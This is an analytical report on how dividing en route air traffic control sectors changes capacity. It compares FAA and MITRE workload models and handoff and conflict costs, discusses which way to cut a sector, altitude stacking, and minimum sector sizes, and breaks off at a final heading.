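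The first split increases capacity because the rule caps a sector at 18 aircraft. Without the cap, a 20-minute sector would be allowed 33, at 36 seconds per aircraft. Two shorter sectors can hold 34 between them, and each team is then limited by the number of aircraft it accepts per hour. Further cuts across the flow cannot relax that limit, since each team still has to accept every flight. The size of the first gain therefore depends on where the FAA set the cap. If a facility used its permitted adjustment to raise the undivided sector's value to 21, the sector would handle 63 flights an hour, and splitting it into two sectors with baseline values would increase that flow by 62% instead of 89%.

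The 2007 model gives smaller but steadier gains, about a third from the first split and a little over a quarter from the second. It has no fixed cap on the aircraft count, so capacity doesn't jump at the first split. It also counts conflict work separately, and each team has less of that as the sector gets shorter. But handoffs limit capacity in this model too. Background work leaves 70% of each hour for traffic. If a handoff takes 15 seconds, a team that did nothing else in that time could accept at most 168 flights an hour, and a row of teams that all handle the same flights can't carry more than that. With the 25-second handoffs of the 2008 refit, the limit drops to about 100, roughly the same as under the MAP rule. The square grids in the previous section avoid this limit because some of their boundaries run along the flow, so no team has to accept every flight.

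The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the MAP table, formerly the American standard, with a workload-based model developed with MITRE. Afshar (2016) had reported criticism that the table's calculation was too simple and that some values did not reflect the point at which a sector became overloaded. According to the 2018 notice, transit time alone takes no account of the complexity of a sector's traffic, and the old method did not cover combinations of sectors. The current rule, the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, keeps the workload-based method, so the 2025 Jacksonville values of 20 and 21 fall under that method and not the transit-time table.

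In one example of that method, ICAO's slides give a sector an alert value of 22 for cruising traffic that needs little separation work, and 17 when the team has to delay climbing or descending aircraft and separation is harder. Weighting the values by how often each type of traffic occurs gives 20. This makes the cap of 18 look more like a planning convention than a limit on how many aircraft a controller can follow. Payne still recommends the transit-time method as a starting point for centers that have never analyzed their capacity.

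### How much time coordination takes

The older research shows that handoffs and coordination contribute to workload, but it contains much less information about how many minutes they take. Mogford (1995), in a review for the FAA, describes a 1985 simulation by Stein in which ten controllers worked one-hour sessions with light, moderate or heavy traffic. Each controller rated their workload once a minute by pressing one of ten buttons. Four variables together had a correlation of 0.85 with the ratings: how tightly aircraft were clustered, the number of outbound handoffs, the total number of flights and the number of inbound handoffs.

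The relationship is strong, and handoffs in both directions contributed to it. But busy periods have more of everything, including handoffs, so the result cannot show how far workload would fall if a boundary were removed and the flights stayed the same.

Schmidt's work in the 1970s gives a better idea of the effort each task takes. He interviewed controllers, recorded them on video and timed tasks directly where he could. Mogford lists the tasks from hardest to easiest: preventing a conflict between crossing aircraft, preventing one aircraft from overtaking another, handoffs, point outs and coordination with other controllers. This ranking applies to single events, so handoffs may still take up more of a controller's hour than conflicts do, because every flight needs one.

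A 1984 FAA formula for judging sector complexity assigned two points to an overflight that needed no special control, five to a departure, and one to each additional act of coordination. Under these weights, a single extra exchange with a neighboring team added half as much to the score as a routine overflight. If a sector were split across the flow, the formula would count each overflight once in each half, doubling its total score. The weights are administrative judgments rather than measured times.

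In a study by Grossberg, 97 controllers at the Chicago center rated 12 possible sources of difficulty, and frequent coordination was among those they cited most. A 1971 study of 134 flights under approach control found that communication with other sectors was related to the presence of conflicts. If this is also true en route, some coordination happens when the team is already busy, so an hourly average would understate the burden.

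The MITRE paper goes further and, citing a 1995 review by Mogford and colleagues, calls coordination the second-largest contributor to complexity, after the number of flights that need clearances. Schmidt's ranking supports a similar claim only if handoffs and point outs count as coordination. Boundary work then ranks second, after conflicts.

None of these results gives the share of working time that controllers spend on handoffs. The 2007 model's published example implies about a quarter, but that figure depends on a fit to traffic counts, and Welch's 2015 refit gives a much smaller share. The model's handoff term also leaves out exceptional cases, such as a phone call about an unplanned altitude.

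### Hopkin's argument that splitting defeats itself

The classic statement of this limit is in Hopkin's *Human Factors in Air Traffic Control* (1982). Hopkin argued that as traffic becomes denser, each controller tends to receive a smaller region. Coordination increases both because there are more aircraft and because each aircraft is handed off more often. Further division eventually becomes "self-defeating", when the coordination it adds exceeds the other work it saves.

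This condition has to apply to each team's workload. A split can increase total work and still add capacity, because more people share the work. In the 2007 model, the undivided 20-minute sector is full at 48 flights an hour, with 48 minutes of work. If managers cut it in half across the flow and traffic stays the same, each team has about 34 minutes of work. The total rises to 67 minutes, but both teams have room for more flights.

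The same calculation shows how much extra coordination would cancel the benefit of splitting. The first split removes about 14 minutes of work an hour from each team's load, or 18 seconds per flight. If the new boundary added more than that to each team's work on every flight, on top of the usual 15-second handoff, both teams would be busier than the original team. The next split, from two sectors to four, removes only 9 seconds per flight. Going from four to eight removes about 4 seconds, which a short conversation about an occasional flight could easily use up.

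If each handoff adds a fixed amount of work, splitting sectors therefore brings diminishing returns and, for cuts across the flow, a ceiling on capacity. Capacity falls only if coordination per flight grows as sectors shrink. That is plausible, since a team with little time and space may have to involve its neighbors in decisions it could once have made alone, but Hopkin did not measure it.

Hopkin's main supporting evidence was a comparison between military and civil controllers in regions where the two services worked separately. He wrote that one of the main reasons they handled different numbers of aircraft was that military controllers usually had much more coordination to do. A military flight that crosses a civil airway, for example, needs an agreed altitude and approximate time. This fits the claim that coordination uses up capacity. But military and civil controllers also handle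 different kinds of flights for different purposes, and Hopkin gave no figures to separate these effects. The comparison also doesn't involve splitting a sector.

Hopkin noted that there were few studies of coordination compared with studies of displays and controls, and suggested this might be because automation had so far changed coordination very little. Thirteen years later, Mogford repeated Hopkin's argument that splitting eventually becomes self-defeating, and credited him, but did not test when this happens. The argument is sound in principle, but neither work shows that any real sector had reached that point.

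### What electronic coordination saves

Much of the coordination Hopkin described took place by voice, but controllers can now send a good deal of it electronically. The FAA's rules allow them to put certain instructions in the fourth line of an aircraft's data block, using short codes: "H" and three digits for an assigned heading, "S" for a speed, "RQ" for a requested altitude. By accepting the handoff, the next controller also confirms receipt of this information, so neither controller has to read it aloud.

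Payne describes the procedure for a flight that asks to climb from a lower sector into a higher one. The lower controller enters the new altitude in the flight plan, clears the aircraft to the top of the lower sector and starts an automated handoff. The upper controller accepts when able, the pilot changes frequency and the climb continues. The automated handoff replaces a conversation between controllers, but the two teams still have to offer, accept and check the flight, and the pilot still has to change frequency.

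Other tools deal with the remaining steps. Computers at neighboring centers exchange flight data and proposed crossing conditions. Controller–pilot data link frees time on the radio by letting controllers send instructions, including frequency changes, as text. The European ATM Master Plan describes "screen to screen" coordination, in which controllers in adjacent sectors negotiate through their displays, and lists reduced workload as a benefit. SKYbrary's *ATC Team Coordination* recommends electronic coordination wherever possible. It also describes a simpler method that needs no new equipment, in which two teams make one agreement for a group of flights over a set period.

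These accounts indicate the direction of the savings but not their size. The closest thing to a recent estimate comes from comparing the FAA's workload threshold of 90% with the 60% of controller time that Brazil and Saudi Arabia treat as available where they have surveillance. Payne attributes the difference mainly to automation, which he says relieves American controllers of duties such as coordinating flight plans and changing frequencies. But the methods count different tasks, so the 30-percentage-point gap does not measure time saved. An older before-and-after study in Mogford's review found that controllers handled more aircraft at the same pace after the FAA introduced an automated radar system for terminal airspace. That system changed several parts of the job at once, so the gain cannot be credited to easier handoffs alone.

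In the 2007 model, if electronic tools cut each handoff from 15 seconds to 10, the undivided 20-minute sector could handle about 7% more flights, and the row of four 5-minute sectors could handle 13% more. The limit for splits across the flow would rise from 168 flights an hour to 252. Faster handoffs therefore add more capacity in airspace that is already divided, and they make further division more worthwhile.

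A more radical approach is to remove the need for agreement in some cases. NATS, the main air traffic control provider in the United Kingdom, notes that arranging a crossing by phone or electronic message takes time and can keep aircraft off their best routes. It describes a concept from SESAR, Europe's air traffic research program, in which new tools would let controllers instruct aircraft beyond their own sector without coordinating first. Controllers in different sectors would then depend on the software to keep their instructions compatible.

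## Conflicts in small sectors and near their boundaries

Splitting a sector can add conflict work as well as handoffs. If managers let more traffic into the parts, the aircraft are more closely packed, so controllers have more conflicts to handle.

### Why full small sectors have more conflicts

In their 2010 paper, Welch and colleagues derive the conflict rate from an imaginary box around each aircraft. At a closing speed of 440 knots, the box sweeps through about 2,000 cubic nautical miles of airspace an hour. In a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles with 16 aircraft, that much airspace contains 3.2 aircraft on average, so each flight has about 3.2 conflicts an hour. Every conflict involves two aircraft, so the team has 26 conflicts an hour to resolve, or 12 at the later closing-speed value of 200 knots.

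Doubling the traffic quadruples the number of conflicts, and squeezing the same aircraft into half the volume doubles it.

If managers split the 16-aircraft sector in half and traffic stays the same, the total stays at 26 conflicts, and each team handles 13 of them, with 8 aircraft at the same density as before. But managers usually split a sector to make room for more flights. In the square block described earlier, sixteen full sectors hold about four times as many aircraft as one. The block then has about sixteen times as many conflicts, or four times as many for each flight that crosses it. Sixteen teams can handle them, but they spend much of the added staff time on conflicts that the added traffic creates.

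These figures assume that aircraft are spread at random. Welch and colleagues observed in 2008 that sectors with high peak counts tend to have more uniform traffic, which lowers closing speeds. If all aircraft flew in perfectly organized streams, conflict work would disappear and density would matter much less.

### When a conflict crosses a boundary

Controllers can often see aircraft beyond their boundary on radar, but they aren't talking to those pilots and may not know what the neighboring team plans. SKYbrary's *Loss of Separation at Sector Boundaries* gives an example in which the computer has not matched an aircraft in the next sector to its flight data. The aircraft's label doesn't stand out, so the controller overlooks the aircraft and clears another flight to descend toward it. Neighboring sectors may also use different separation standards, so one team may see a problem that the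 other doesn't.

Even when both teams notice the conflict, they have to agree on a solution and carry it out in time. *Conflicts with Adjacent Sectors*, also from SKYbrary, describes a case in which two controllers agree on a descent, but the instruction comes too late for the aircraft to reach the agreed altitude by the boundary. A turn can also come too late, since it needs the next team's approval once a handoff has started, and a turn toward a third sector may involve another team.

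Small sectors leave less room to avoid these exchanges. An aircraft flying at 550 knots covers 46 nautical miles in five minutes. The undivided square block is 78 nautical miles wide, each quarter is 39 and each sixteenth is less than 20. A controller in one of the smaller sectors who tried to resolve conflicts five minutes ahead would usually be planning for another controller's airspace.

Geometry gives a rough estimate of the share of conflicts that cross a boundary. Suppose two aircraft are 7 nautical miles apart, at a random place and in a random direction, over a large grid of square sectors. The chance that they are in different sectors is 11% if each sector is the size of the undivided block, 22% if it is the size of a quarter and 42% if it is the size of a sixteenth. The true shares are probably higher, because controllers have to detect conflicts while the aircraft are farther apart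 and sectors also have boundaries above and below.

The 2007 workload equation in effect gives each team half the work of a conflict that crosses its boundary. In practice, both teams may have to study the whole problem and then discuss it. The table shows how this extra work would affect the capacity of the square block.

| Work on each conflict that crosses a boundary | One sector | Four sectors | Sixteen sectors | Sixteen compared with one |
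|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 seconds, shared between two teams | 13 aircraft | 26 aircraft | 51 aircraft | 4.0 times |
| 50 seconds for each team | 12 | 24 | 45 | 3.7 times |
| 100 seconds for each team | 12 | 22 | 38 | 3.2 times |

If both teams spend 100 seconds, sixteen sectors lose about a quarter of their capacity and the single sector loses less than a tenth. Boundary conflicts therefore make returns diminish faster, but they do not produce a ceiling in this calculation, because at worst every conflict involves two teams. Capacity would reach a ceiling only if the work per conflict kept growing as sectors shrank, for example because more teams had to agree.

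The 100 seconds is an assumption, and few simulations measure the real figure. In one that comes close, researchers moved sector boundaries while controllers handled simulated traffic, and recorded the controllers' workload ratings. The changes themselves raised workload by 16.9%. Average workload was also 12.7% higher with the new sector designs, and this increase was correlated with traffic crossings moving closer to a boundary and with more flights staying in a sector only briefly. The result suggests that crossings near a boundary are harder to manage, but it can't separate their effect from that of the extra handoffs that short stays bring. Workload ratings also don't show how many fewer aircraft a team could have handled.

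Safety studies are more common, but they do not measure the time controllers spend on the conflicts they resolve successfully, which is what affects capacity. EUROCONTROL's *Operational Safety Study* (2015) examined the detection of conflicts with adjacent sectors because this was one of the European network's top five safety priorities. It identified five basic ways in which poor coordination between sectors leads to a loss of separation, and eight potential barriers against it.

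### The 2015 refit

Welch's final report for the FAA is the most extensive attempt to divide controllers' work among handoffs, conflicts and recurring tasks. Welch used traffic from 2007, the busiest year on record for American airspace. For each of the 20 continental centers, the data give every sector's highest aircraft count on each of the center's ten busiest days, for a total of 9,170 sector-days (one sector on one day). The records also give each sector's volume, the average transit time at the peak, and the share of flights that changed altitude by more than 2,000 feet.

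Welch removed 248 counts that exceeded the model's calculated capacity by more than four aircraft. They came from large terminal and oceanic sectors, where extra staff or special airspace designs allow more traffic. The exclusion is reasonable, but Welch used the model under test to identify the exceptions.

Low demand keeps most of the remaining 8,922 peaks below capacity, so only about a tenth of the sector-days help to define the upper edge of the counts. To fit that edge, Welch required the calculated capacity to exceed the observed peak on at least 95% of sector-days, then looked for the task times with the smallest average gap between the two. Because the observed peaks are fixed, this meant finding the lowest average capacity that met the 95% requirement. A computer tried about 2.56 million combinations of four values. The best had an average gap of 5.9 aircraft, much of it due to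 low demand.

In that solution, handing each flight into and out of the sector takes the team 3.2 seconds in total. Recurring tasks take 17 seconds per aircraft every 600 seconds, or 2.8% of the team's time for each aircraft present. The 600 seconds is arbitrary, since only the ratio affects the result. The recurring workload rises by 44% if every aircraft changes altitude, because controllers have to monitor climbs and descents more closely. The fourth value is 1.9 nautical miles, the distance by which two aircraft close while the team deals with a conflict (the conflict time multiplied by the closing speed). Welch kept the 80% workload limit but set background work to zero, reasoning that controllers can postpone it during a short peak.

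The average sector has a transit time of 872 seconds and a calculated capacity of about 17 aircraft. With that many aircraft in level flight, the team spends just under 4 minutes of every hour on handoffs and 29 minutes on recurring tasks. Welch reports that handoffs typically account for less than 10% of the workload in most sectors at capacity. In the national average at capacity, recurring work is about five times as large as either handoff or conflict work, which implies a handoff share of about 14%. Sectors with very short transit times probably raise the average.

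In sectors smaller than 2,000 cubic nautical miles, conflicts are the largest source of work near capacity. Recurring tasks take more time than conflicts when there are six aircraft or fewer, but conflicts take more time than handoffs as soon as there are two. These sectors are a small fraction of the total, but they show what further splitting might lead to.

### Do handoffs or conflicts limit small sectors?

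Welch says the result contradicts the "conventional operational wisdom" that handoff work determines how small a sector can usefully be. Welch attributes this view to a 1989 description of terminal air traffic control by Mundra, of the MITRE Corporation. Terminal controllers handle flights near airports, while Welch's model is for en route sectors, so even if the result is right, it does not show that Mundra's view is wrong for terminal airspace.

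Welch and colleagues had also challenged the conventional view in 2008. Their final fit to northeastern sectors gave 28 seconds per handoff pair and no recurring work. Handoffs took the most time in sectors above about 2,000 cubic nautical miles, and conflicts did in smaller ones. Conflicts also become the largest source of work at about that size in the 2015 refit, but this agreement is less convincing than it looks because the two fits differ almost ninefold on how long handoffs take. Other fits lie between them. For the 2010 national fit, *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather* (Cho, Welch and Underhill, 2011) gives 13 seconds, and *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction* (Welch, Cho and colleagues, 2013) gives 14.

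The next table applies each set of values to the same small sector, which has a square base, a height of 10,000 feet and a volume of 1,000 cubic nautical miles, with all aircraft in level flight. An aircraft crosses it in 2 minutes and 41 seconds. The last three columns show how the team would spend each hour at capacity. All the fits except the one from 2015 also allow 6 minutes for background tasks.

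| Fit | Handoff pair (seconds) | Separation lost per conflict (nautical miles) | Recurring work per aircraft (share of time) | Handoffs (minutes) | Conflicts (minutes) | Recurring tasks (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, Northeast | 15 | 6.1 | 0.7% | 23 | 18 | 2 |
| 2008, Northeast | 28 | 3.4 | 0 | 35 | 7 | 0 |
| 2010, national | 13 | 1.8 | 1.3% | 28 | 10 | 4 |
| 2013, national | 14 | 1.6 | 1.5% | 29 | 8 | 5 |
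| 2015, national | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.8% | 10 | 23 | 15 |

Conflicts create more work than handoffs in this sector only under the 2015 values. The 2013 and 2015 fits are especially hard to reconcile because both started from the same 9,170 sector-days. In 2015, Welch linked altitude changes to recurring work instead of conflict work. This probably explains only a small part of the difference, since a version of the 2015 model that ignored altitude changes still gave just 4.8 seconds per handoff pair. Dropping background work does not explain it either, because the time this frees makes all the fitted task times longer. The most likely remaining cause is the change in scoring. In 2013, the researchers rewarded close matches between peaks and capacities and ignored sectors with low demand, while in 2015 Welch minimized the average gap over all sectors.

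The 2015 report also examines 38 solutions that fit nearly as well as the best one, with an average gap within 1% of the minimum, a difference of less than 0.06 of an aircraft. Their handoff times range from 1.6 to 5.8 seconds. At 5.8 seconds, handoffs take more of the average team's time than conflicts at every level of traffic, which reverses part of the report's ranking. Welch gives little weight to such solutions because more than thirty others fit better, and the eight closest to the best one match it on the relative importance of handoffs and conflicts. The closest has a handoff time of 3.6 seconds. This is good evidence that the search was stable under the chosen scoring rule, but the 2013 result suggests that another reasonable rule can move the answer much further than the range of 1.6 to 5.8 seconds.

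Welch and colleagues had already noted this weakness in 2013. Among solutions with nearly equal scores, they could raise handoff work by 24% and cut conflict work by 34% while changing average capacity by only 2%. Peak counts are therefore a much better guide to how many aircraft a team can handle than to which tasks keep it busy.

The MAP rule also makes the 2015 fit harder to interpret, because managers use it to restrict traffic. Welch found that a model based only on handoffs fitted the counts slightly better than one based only on recurring tasks, even though recurring tasks dominate the full model. According to the report, this is most likely because the MAP rule, which is based on transit time, had shaped the traffic.

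The rule's upper limit may also have inflated the estimate of recurring work. In the model, recurring tasks eventually stop the aircraft count from rising as sectors get larger. If the MAP limit or low demand holds down the counts in large sectors, fitting the model to them can overestimate recurring work and underestimate handoff work. Welch points out that managers can adjust the limits, that large sectors often have little traffic anyway, and that the rule allows more aircraft in the smallest sectors than they ever hold. The last point makes the peaks in small sectors more reliable. But the model uses the same task times for sectors of every size, so an error from large sectors also affects the estimates for small ones.

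The handoff time of 3.2 seconds is also hard to believe if taken literally. Every flight normally needs one radio exchange when it enters a sector and another when it leaves, and a single exchange takes nine seconds in ICAO's Brazilian example. One possible explanation is that teams do some of this work before or after traffic peaks that last only a minute or two. Another is that the fitted recurring work includes some handoff work. An aircraft crossing the average sector needs about 25 seconds of recurring work, or 28 seconds with handoffs. Schmidt's simulations in the 1970s gave the same total for routine work in high-altitude sectors. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the refit changed the split between handoff and recurring work more than the total.

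That division strongly affects how much splitting helps, because each new sector in a row repeats handoff work but shares recurring work. In the 2007 model, a row of sectors that every flight crosses can handle at most 168 flights an hour. With 3.2-second handoffs and no background work, that limit would rise to 900, far too high to matter in practice. The division also affects the estimated benefit of faster handoffs. In the 2008 fit, halving handoff work raised the combined capacity of the northeastern sectors by 32%, while halving conflict work raised it by 17%. With the 2015 values, halving the handoff time would add only about 6% to the capacity of a square sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles.

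Researchers still concluded from the 2008 and 2013 fits that conflicts dominate very small sectors, which seems to contradict the table. The difference is probably due to the real sectors they studied. Welch and colleagues reported in 2007 that sector heights ranged from 1,000 to more than 50,000 feet, so a sector can have a small volume because it is shallow or because it is short. Aircraft in a shallow, wide sector are close together and stay for a long time, so the team has more conflicts per handoff. Many flights in small sectors near airports are also climbing or descending, which adds to conflict work in these fits.

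The 2013 paper's hourly flow estimates fit this explanation. Welch and colleagues estimated that flow peaks at about 120 aircraft an hour in sectors of 5,000 cubic nautical miles and falls to about 50 in sectors of 2,000, and they attributed the drop to conflicts. But with the task times from the same paper, a square sector of 2,000 cubic nautical miles with level traffic could still accept about 120 aircraft an hour. Much of the drop must therefore come from the shape of the sectors and the kind of traffic they handle, rather than from small size alone.

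The evidence that conflicts can limit small, crowded sectors is therefore stronger than the evidence that handoffs hardly matter. Handoffs probably still limit capacity more than conflicts do where sectors are short and traffic is level and well organized, but conflicts are more likely to set the limit where sectors are shallow or flights cross while climbing and descending. Timing controllers' tasks in small sectors at busy moments would test this more directly than fitting another model to aircraft counts.

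## How small a sector can be and which way to cut it

Cutting a sector in half gives each team half the airspace whichever way the cut runs, but only flights that cross the new boundary need another handoff. Much of the benefit therefore depends on the direction of the cut.

### Along the flow or across it

The square block from the earlier calculation has a volume of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, and all its traffic flies parallel to one side. In the 2007 workload model, one team can handle 12.7 aircraft there at once, which allows 89 flights an hour. Managers could cut the block into two rectangles, each 78 nautical miles by 39. If they cut along the traffic flow, each flight still spends eight and a half minutes in its sector. Each half can handle 10.3 aircraft at once, and the two together allow 145 flights an hour, a gain of 63%. If they cut across the flow, each flight spends half that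 time in each sector. Each half can then handle only 7.8 aircraft at once, and the block allows 110 flights an hour, a gain of 23%.

The rectangles are the same size and shape in both cases, so the whole difference comes from handoffs. At capacity, each team spends 27 minutes of every hour on handoffs after a cut across the flow and 18 minutes after a cut along it.

Most real traffic is mixed, so the next table shows the same calculation for different shares of flights crossing the new boundary. The calculation assumes that those flights spend half their time on each side and that the mix of directions doesn't change how often conflicts occur.

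| Share of flights that cross the new boundary | Aircraft in each half | Flights through the block per hour | Gain over one sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 145 | 63% |
| A quarter | 9.6 | 135 | 51% |
| Half | 8.9 | 126 | 41% |
| Three quarters | 8.3 | 117 | 31% |
| All | 7.8 | 110 | 23% |

The direction of the cut matters more when handoffs take longer. With the values from the final 2008 fit, including a handoff time of 28 seconds instead of 15, a cut along the flow adds 79% to capacity and a cut across it only 7%. With the 2015 values, including a handoff time of 3.2 seconds, the gains are 74% and 58%. If handoffs really took so little time, planners could worry much less about direction. The cut along the flow adds more capacity with all three sets of values.

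The gap widens with more teams. Under the 2007 values, four long strips would handle 227 flights an hour, a two-by-two grid 183, and a row of four sectors that every flight crosses 127. But each strip would be less than 20 nautical miles wide. About 28% of conflicts in the strips would involve two sectors, compared with 22% in the two-by-two grid, according to the geometric estimate in the previous section. The model leaves out the extra work these conflicts cause.

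A cut along the flow also requires at least two streams of traffic with enough space between them for the boundary. ICAO's *Airspace Volumes & Sectorisation*, a set of slides for European design workshops, advises designers not to put a sector boundary on the center line of a route. Aircraft on that route would fly along the boundary, and both teams would have to watch them. If nearly all the traffic follows one airway, managers have to cut across the flow or by altitude.

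### Why busy sectors are long

Designers often stretch sectors along the main flow to reduce handoff work, according to Welch and colleagues, who found some high-capacity sectors up to four times as long as they were wide. Stretching raises capacity without adding a team. Suppose four teams share a square region 156 nautical miles on a side, and all flights cross it in the same direction. If each team has a square quarter, every flight passes through two sectors, and the region can handle about 179 flights an hour. If each team instead has an equal strip running the full length of the region in the direction of flight, every flight passes through only one sector, and the region can handle about 220 flights an hour, 23% more.

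This gain depends on the traffic keeping its direction. If storms turned the whole flow by 90 degrees, each flight would cross all four strips, and the region could handle only about 125 flights an hour, while the square sectors would still handle 179. Long sectors therefore suit routes that stay busy in the same direction all day.

The angle at which flights cross a boundary also matters. In *Automatic Airspace Sectorisation*, Flener and Pearson (2012) reviewed 16 computer methods for drawing sectors. One, by Sabhnani and colleagues, requires the main flows to cross boundaries at close to a right angle. An aircraft flying at 550 knots spends about 65 seconds within 5 nautical miles of a boundary if it crosses at a right angle, but more than three minutes if it crosses at 20 degrees. During that time, either team may need the other's agreement to turn it.

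### Stacking sectors by altitude

For cruising traffic, a cut by altitude works like a cut along the flow. Each flight stays in one layer and spends as long there as it did in the undivided sector, so the 2007 model gives the same 63% gain. A horizontal boundary also creates few shared conflicts, because level flights just above and below it are normally 1,000 feet apart already.

Each layer keeps the full width of the original sector, which helps in bad weather. In ICAO's record of its June 2025 meeting, the FAA's Vern Payne said that splitting airspace vertically adds capacity by reducing workload, "without sacrificing flexibility for aircraft to deviate around weather." In the square block, a flight in the middle of a strip 39 nautical miles wide would enter another team's airspace if it went 20 nautical miles off course to avoid a storm. In a layer 78 nautical miles wide, it could go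 nearly twice as far and stay with the same controller.

The FAA's planning figures for the Jacksonville split amount to a capacity gain of 95%. For the square block, the model predicts a gain of only 63% with the 2007 values and 74% with the 2015 ones. The real sector has a different size and shape, but its capacity would nearly double only if the controllers' work hardly depended on how closely the aircraft are packed.

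At the same meeting, a controller from the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, described a similar split at about 29,000 feet. Most traffic above that altitude was only passing over, and most coordination about climbs and descents took place below it. After the split, the lower team no longer had to answer calls from overflights while managing crossing traffic, and it only had to climb departures to 29,000 feet. The controller said this had reduced the workload a great deal, but gave no traffic counts. The altitude probably explains much of the benefit, because few flights needed to cross the boundary there.

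Other planners have divided airspace into similar layers. EUROCONTROL's *Economic Differentiation Between Lower and Upper Airspace* sorts European sectors into lower, transition and upper classes, which roughly match aircraft near airports, those climbing or descending between levels, and those in cruise. Yousefi and Donohue's American design method, included in Flener and Pearson's review, uses three layers with boundaries at about 21,000 and 31,000 feet.

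Climbing and descending flights remove much of the advantage. If every flight climbs through both layers, each one needs two sets of handoff tasks, and the gain drops from 63% to 23% (last row of the table). Even 23% is probably too high, because the model leaves out delays in entering the next layer. If the upper team is too busy to accept the handoff, the aircraft has to level off at the top of the lower sector and wait.

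ICAO advises against sector designs that cause such stepped climbs and descents. It also warns that a single vertical band is unlikely to suit every type of aircraft, because some climb much faster than others. Near airports, designers can instead divide the airspace geographically, so that one controller handles all the levels in an area and can climb and descend aircraft without asking a colleague. That controller must handle arrivals, departures and passing traffic together, and flights that cross several areas need more coordination.

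A climbing aircraft also spends very little time with each team when layers are thin. Welch and colleagues assumed a climb rate of 2,000 feet a minute for traffic around Toronto. At that rate, an aircraft climbs through a 10,000-foot layer in five minutes and a 2,000-foot layer in one. Flener and Pearson describe a method by Leiden and colleagues that requires each layer to be at least two flight levels high. That minimum may be enough for cruising aircraft, but few teams could do anything useful for a flight that climbs through their sector in a minute.

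### How much time a team needs

A team has only part of an aircraft's transit time in which to act. The controller first has to take the pilot's call and fit the flight into the traffic, and once the team has offered the aircraft to the next sector, it can no longer redirect the flight alone. If the team makes the offer one minute before the boundary, it has four minutes to act alone during a five-minute transit, but only one during a two-minute transit.

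Turning an aircraft to avoid a conflict also takes time. At 550 knots, an aircraft that turns 30 degrees off course needs about 65 seconds to move 5 nautical miles to one side and about as long to return. The whole maneuver takes a little over two minutes and about 17 nautical miles of forward flight, not counting the time spent turning. Many conflicts need a smaller deviation because the aircraft would have passed some distance apart anyway, and a change of altitude may need less room. But in a sector that aircraft cross in two minutes, a team that had to move a flight the full 5 nautical miles could not complete the maneuver before the aircraft left.

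Part of this work can begin before the aircraft arrives, since the receiving team already has its flight data and can usually see it on radar. Preparing early shortens the time the team needs after the pilot calls, but the team then relies more on its neighbor to keep the flight on its expected course. Controllers depend more on decisions made elsewhere as each flight spends less time in their sector.

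### Two minutes and ten nautical miles

The clearest published figures come from sector-design software. Flener and Pearson list a minimum stay, "say two minutes," for every flight that enters a sector. The stay should be long enough to justify the coordination and give the team time to manage conflicts. They also list a minimum distance, "say ten nautical miles," between existing flight paths and a sector's boundaries, so that each team can deal with its conflicts without involving a neighbor.

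Both numbers are only examples, as the word "say" indicates, and the methods in the review vary in whether they use such limits. Three of the 16 require a minimum stay, and five require a minimum distance. Another method, by Xue, sets no fixed limit but scores designs partly by how few flights have short stays and how far route crossings lie from the boundaries. The sector-building program that EUROCONTROL's research center supplies with its simulation software treats the minimum stay as a preference it can override.

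Taken literally, the two example figures would still limit how far managers could divide the square block. An aircraft at 550 knots covers about 18 nautical miles in the minimum stay of two minutes. A flight path that stays 10 nautical miles from the boundary on each side needs a sector at least 20 nautical miles wide. If managers cut the block into sixteen squares, each is about 19.5 nautical miles wide and takes 2 minutes and 8 seconds to cross, which meets the minimum stay but falls about half a nautical mile short of the minimum width. Sixteen square sectors are therefore about the practical limit under these rules, although the workload equation would allow many more.

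Whether aircraft meet a minimum stay depends on where the routes run as well as on the size of the sector. Even in the undivided block, an aircraft that cuts diagonally across a corner stays for less than two minutes if it enters within about 13 nautical miles of that corner. Designers can avoid such short stays by moving the boundary, or they can leave it where it is and let controllers use a point out.

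Route crossings also limit where designers can draw boundaries. ICAO's workshop slides advise them to avoid crossings too close to a boundary, and to keep each holding area, where aircraft circle while they wait to land, inside one sector. The slides give no distances. If every crossing had to be at least 10 nautical miles from a boundary, two crossings 30 nautical miles apart on the same route would leave a 10-mile stretch for a boundary between them, and two crossings less than 20 nautical miles apart would leave no room for one. A busy area with many crossings close together may therefore have to stay in one sector even when its team is overloaded.

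No single minimum size or transit time seems to be in general use. Britain's version of the European Union's rules, in the Civil Aviation Authority's *Part C — Airspace design principles*, requires designers to start with the routes or traffic flows and then adjust routes and sectors until they are compatible. It also requires sectors that managers can combine in different ways as demand changes, but it sets no minimum size. The FAA's former table of alert thresholds started at a transit time of three minutes, which suggests that its planners expected sectors about that short, but the table set limits on traffic and did not prohibit smaller sectors.

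There are good reasons to set the minimum case by case. Two minutes may be enough for a single stream of level flights that the previous team has already spaced out, but would be far too short where departures climb through crossing traffic. A universal minimum would have to be long enough for the difficult sectors, so it would rule out useful cuts in the easy ones.

Software that puts too few limits on shape can produce sectors that score well but that controllers could not use. In a master's thesis that Flener and Pearson supervised, Jägare (2011) wrote a program that minimized the number of places where flights enter sectors. Its designs were much better by that measure than those from EUROCONTROL's program, but some of the sectors were in separate pieces or had highly irregular outlines. Flener and Pearson wrote that controllers would be very uncomfortable working in them. A team has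 to remember where its sector's boundaries are, so an awkward shape can add work even if it removes handoffs.

### Frequencies, positions and training

A sector large enough to work still needs its own radio frequency. Aviation voice radio travels roughly in a straight line, and an aircraft at 37,000 feet is within line of sight of ground stations more than 200 nautical miles away. Transmissions in a high-altitude sector therefore reach far beyond its boundaries, and nearby sectors cannot use the same frequency without interference. Stacking sectors by altitude reduces handoffs, but each extra layer needs another frequency over the same large area. European countries have to coordinate these frequency assignments across their borders.

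Each open sector also needs a working position with radar and communications equipment, and controllers who know that airspace. Flener and Pearson note that controllers specialize in particular sectors and take several years to qualify on new ones. A cut that looks worthwhile in a workload model may therefore take years to implement, and moving the boundary again a year later would waste much of that training.

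Small sectors can be open for only part of the day. Payne explains that the FAA combines sectors when traffic is light and opens them as demand grows, using forecasts up to four hours ahead. If normal peak traffic requires every sector to be open, the FAA schedules enough controllers for all of them, with a reserve for breaks and other duties. To open a sector, the current controller briefs the new team, moves the pilots in that airspace to the new frequency and hands off their aircraft. This adds work just as traffic is building, so managers have to split a sector before its team reaches capacity.

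### The smallest sectors on record

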